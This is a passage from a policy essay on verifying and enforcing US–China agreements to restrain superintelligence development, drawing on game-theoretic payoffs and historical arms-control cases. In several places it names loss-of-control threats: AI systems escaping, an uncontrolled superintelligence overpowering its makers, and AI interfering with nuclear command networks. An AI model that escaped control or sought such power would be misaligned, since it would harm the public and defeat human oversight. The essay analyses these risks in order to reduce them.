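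Finding secret sites is a separate problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) cites one analysis as evidence that states could detect a facility with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, but that analysis doesn't establish the smallest facility they could detect. The paper also leaves open how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, and what either would do after finding a violation. Early detection protects a state only if it can respond, for example by resuming its own work.

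Limits on research may be even harder to check, because research can take less computing power than training a large model. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 candidate mechanisms, some for finding covert projects and others for monitoring declared laboratories and chips, but a working system may still be far off. Rendall and colleagues expect better algorithms to let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware in the long run. Inspectors who watched only the biggest data centres would then miss more and more of this work.

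A country could also pass every inspection and still build a dangerous system. Inspectors might confirm that a model stayed under a limit on computing power or on a test score, but Baker and colleagues point out that somebody still has to work out whether such rules address the danger.

Nuclear inspectors had an easier job than AI inspectors would. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) gives the example of the 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles. Inspectors could distinguish types of missile by measuring the neutrons they gave off. No comparable instrument can show in advance that an AI model will do harm, and researchers can't yet examine a model's internal workings well enough to tell.

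### *The Manhattan Trap*

Katzke and Futerman argue that verification doesn't need to be close to perfect if both governments see how dangerous a race would be. They start from two assumptions that people use to justify racing to superintelligence. One is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, even over a nuclear power. The other is that states know this, act rationally and put their own survival first.

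Katzke and Futerman argue that anyone who accepts these assumptions should also expect a race to be disastrous, though they don't defend the assumptions themselves. A rival that saw itself losing might attack. A system able to defeat any army would threaten its own makers if they lost control of it, and a race would leave them little time to learn how to control it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge of the system could overpower their own country's institutions.

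If both governments believe this, each prefers mutual restraint to winning. *The Manhattan Trap* uses the same payoffs as the earlier example of a race, except that mutual restraint is worth 10 instead of 3. By the same calculation, a state should hold back if it sees more than a 1 in 9 chance (about 11 per cent) that its rival will too, compared with 50 per cent in the earlier example. When both governments dread a race more, each needs less assurance that the other will hold back.

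However, these payoffs apply only if the fear is real. A government that was only pretending might prefer winning to mutual restraint, and would then do better by racing whatever its rival did. Inspections would have to deter it even though it did not fear uncontrollable AI.

A government that feigned its fear of losing control might still hold back because it feared war. Its rival could then rely on that restraint even if it misunderstood the reason. The prospect of AI concentrating power is less likely to restrain a government, because it might attract a leader who expected to hold that power.

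The assumption that states understand the stakes is also doubtful. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has experienced it.

Even sincere fear on both sides may not stop a government from building superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* gives an example in which Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds one, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Washington considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, whether or not China keeps control, so it builds despite its fear. An agreement would change that decision only if verification cut the chance of China building one to below 10 per cent.

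Katzke and Futerman are optimistic that an agreement could be verified. They think a superintelligence project would need enormous data centres that a rival could see from outside, and that it would be easier to tell apart from civilian work than AI in general is. They acknowledge that this could change if developers learned to spread training over many sites or needed much less computing power.

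### Promises that nobody can inspect

Some promises, such as the November agreement to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, depend on sincerity because no inspector can check them. A foreign intelligence agency would struggle to find out whether an officer had considered a machine's recommendation or approved it automatically.

Lonergan (2026) points out in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* that the incident channel Trump and Xi agreed to in September has no means of verification or enforcement either. She suggests judging it as a confidence-building measure, a voluntary step that makes rivals more transparent to each other and may reduce the risk of accidental escalation.

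Such a channel is most useful when there is no time to check anything. American and Chinese experts in AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) say that an AI system that interfered with a nuclear command network could leave Washington or Beijing only minutes to decide whether the other had attacked. Suppose Beijing told Washington that one of its AI systems had escaped and that it had not ordered an attack. A real attacker might send the same message to delay a response. Washington would be more likely to believe Beijing if several of its earlier reports of smaller escapes had turned out to be true.

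The usual model for the channel is the pair of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers that Washington and Moscow agreed to set up in 1987, which exchange notices about arms control treaties around the clock. The main objection to copying them, according to *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026), is that the two governments report on their own weapons, while private companies develop the most advanced AI. Some of this year's hacks by AI models became known only when the companies themselves reported them.

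A sincere government might stay silent because it didn't know an AI had escaped. It could reduce that risk by requiring companies to report incidents to it promptly. A rival can't check the reason for every silence, but it can see whether such a law exists and whether the government punishes companies that break it.

Deterrence can also depend on sincere fear. Katzke and Futerman suggest that an agreement might need little enforcement, because leaders who understood the danger of a race would not want to restart it. The implied threat is that if one side breaks the agreement, the other will race too and both may lose control of their AI. But a government that trusts its own engineers has little reason to fear that outcome. It would worry only about losing the race, and if it expected to win, the threat might not deter it.

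### How insincere words can bind

A promise can restrain a government that doesn't mean it. The political theorist Jon Elster called this the "civilising force of hypocrisy". He studied the assemblies that wrote constitutions in Philadelphia and Paris in the late eighteenth century, where delegates often had to defend their private interests as matters of principle. A delegate who had appealed to a principle couldn't easily drop it when it became inconvenient. The principle also couldn't match his interests too neatly, or listeners would notice the self-interest. Delegates therefore sometimes had to support fairer proposals than they wanted.

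A government that feigned fear of AI to restrain a rival would face similar pressure. It would find it awkward to exempt its own laboratories after arguing that humans must control AI, and it might accept some limits on itself to keep the argument believable.

Frank Schimmelfennig, a political scientist, described a stronger version that he called rhetorical entrapment. In the 1990s, several members of the European Union expected to lose money or influence if poorer, formerly communist countries joined. But they had long presented the union as open to Europe's democracies. Supporters of enlargement kept reminding them of this, and the reluctant members gave way because they didn't want to disown their professed values. Eight formerly communist countries joined in 2004.

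Washington and Beijing would be harder to trap because neither depends as much on the other's good opinion. Their statements are also vaguer. Beijing could claim to have kept AI "under human control" as long as the Party controlled the companies that made it, and Trump has promised little that anyone could quote back at him. A commitment to test every advanced model before release would be much harder to reinterpret.

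A government's own citizens may hold it to its word. In 1975 the Soviet Union signed the Helsinki Final Act, mainly to get other countries to accept Europe's post-war borders. The act also contained human rights promises that Soviet leaders didn't intend to keep. Dissidents formed groups to document violations, and Western governments used their reports. Soviet authorities imprisoned many of the dissidents, and the Moscow group disbanded in 1982. Chinese researchers who quoted Xi to demand stricter rules for a favoured company might also be taking a risk.

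In another part of the Helsinki Final Act, governments promised to announce large military exercises in advance. In 1986 the Soviet Union went further and agreed to let foreign inspectors observe military activities on its territory. Mikhail Gorbachev's new leadership probably explains more of this than the earlier promise does, but his diplomats had existing rules to build on.

Institutions can also survive their founders' motives. The court of arbitration created by the 1899 Hague conference still exists, although the tsar's proposal to freeze armies failed. The risk reduction centre in Moscow outlasted the Soviet Union. If Trump and Xi set up their incident channel mainly to have something to announce, it could still give their successors trained staff and a working connection in a crisis. But it would need regular use, since an unused channel might fail when needed.

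### After a pretence is exposed

Hypocrisy can also do lasting damage if people discover it. In 1917, British newspapers spread a story that Germany was boiling down the bodies of its own soldiers for fat. The British government accepted in 1925 that this was untrue. In 1943 Victor Cavendish-Bentinck, who chaired Britain's Joint Intelligence Committee, doubted accurate reports that the Germans were killing people in gas chambers, and wrote that they reminded him of the earlier story.

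Exaggeration can have the same effect as invention. In August 2013 Prime Minister David Cameron asked the House of Commons to support military action in principle after a chemical attack near Damascus. He admitted that the false claims about Iraqi weapons ten years earlier had poisoned public opinion. The Commons voted against him by 285 to 272. Some members had other reasons to oppose action, but the attack was real, and UN inspectors soon confirmed the use of the nerve agent sarin. Cameron had not been in government when Britain made the claims about Iraq, so people can distrust a sincere leader because a predecessor exaggerated.

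The same thing could happen with AI. An analyst who thinks governments rarely claim to be alarmed when they aren't might be 90 per cent sure that a warning is sincere, as in one of the earlier examples, and recommend an unverified agreement that requires 80 per cent confidence. If someone then exposed a government for faking alarm, the analyst might decide that faking is common. After the next warning, the analyst would be only 53 per cent sure, as in the other example, and would advise against the same agreement even if the new warning was sincere.

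An agreement that needed only 33 per cent would survive the scandal. Governments therefore have a reason to develop verification while they still somewhat believe each other, because they may need it most when they no longer do.

If voters learned that a minister had faked a fear of uncontrollable AI, they might decide that the danger was fake too and stop listening to the honest scientists who had warned about it. A false accusation of faking could do the same harm if enough people believed it, so officials should have good evidence before they publicly accuse a rival government of faking its alarm.
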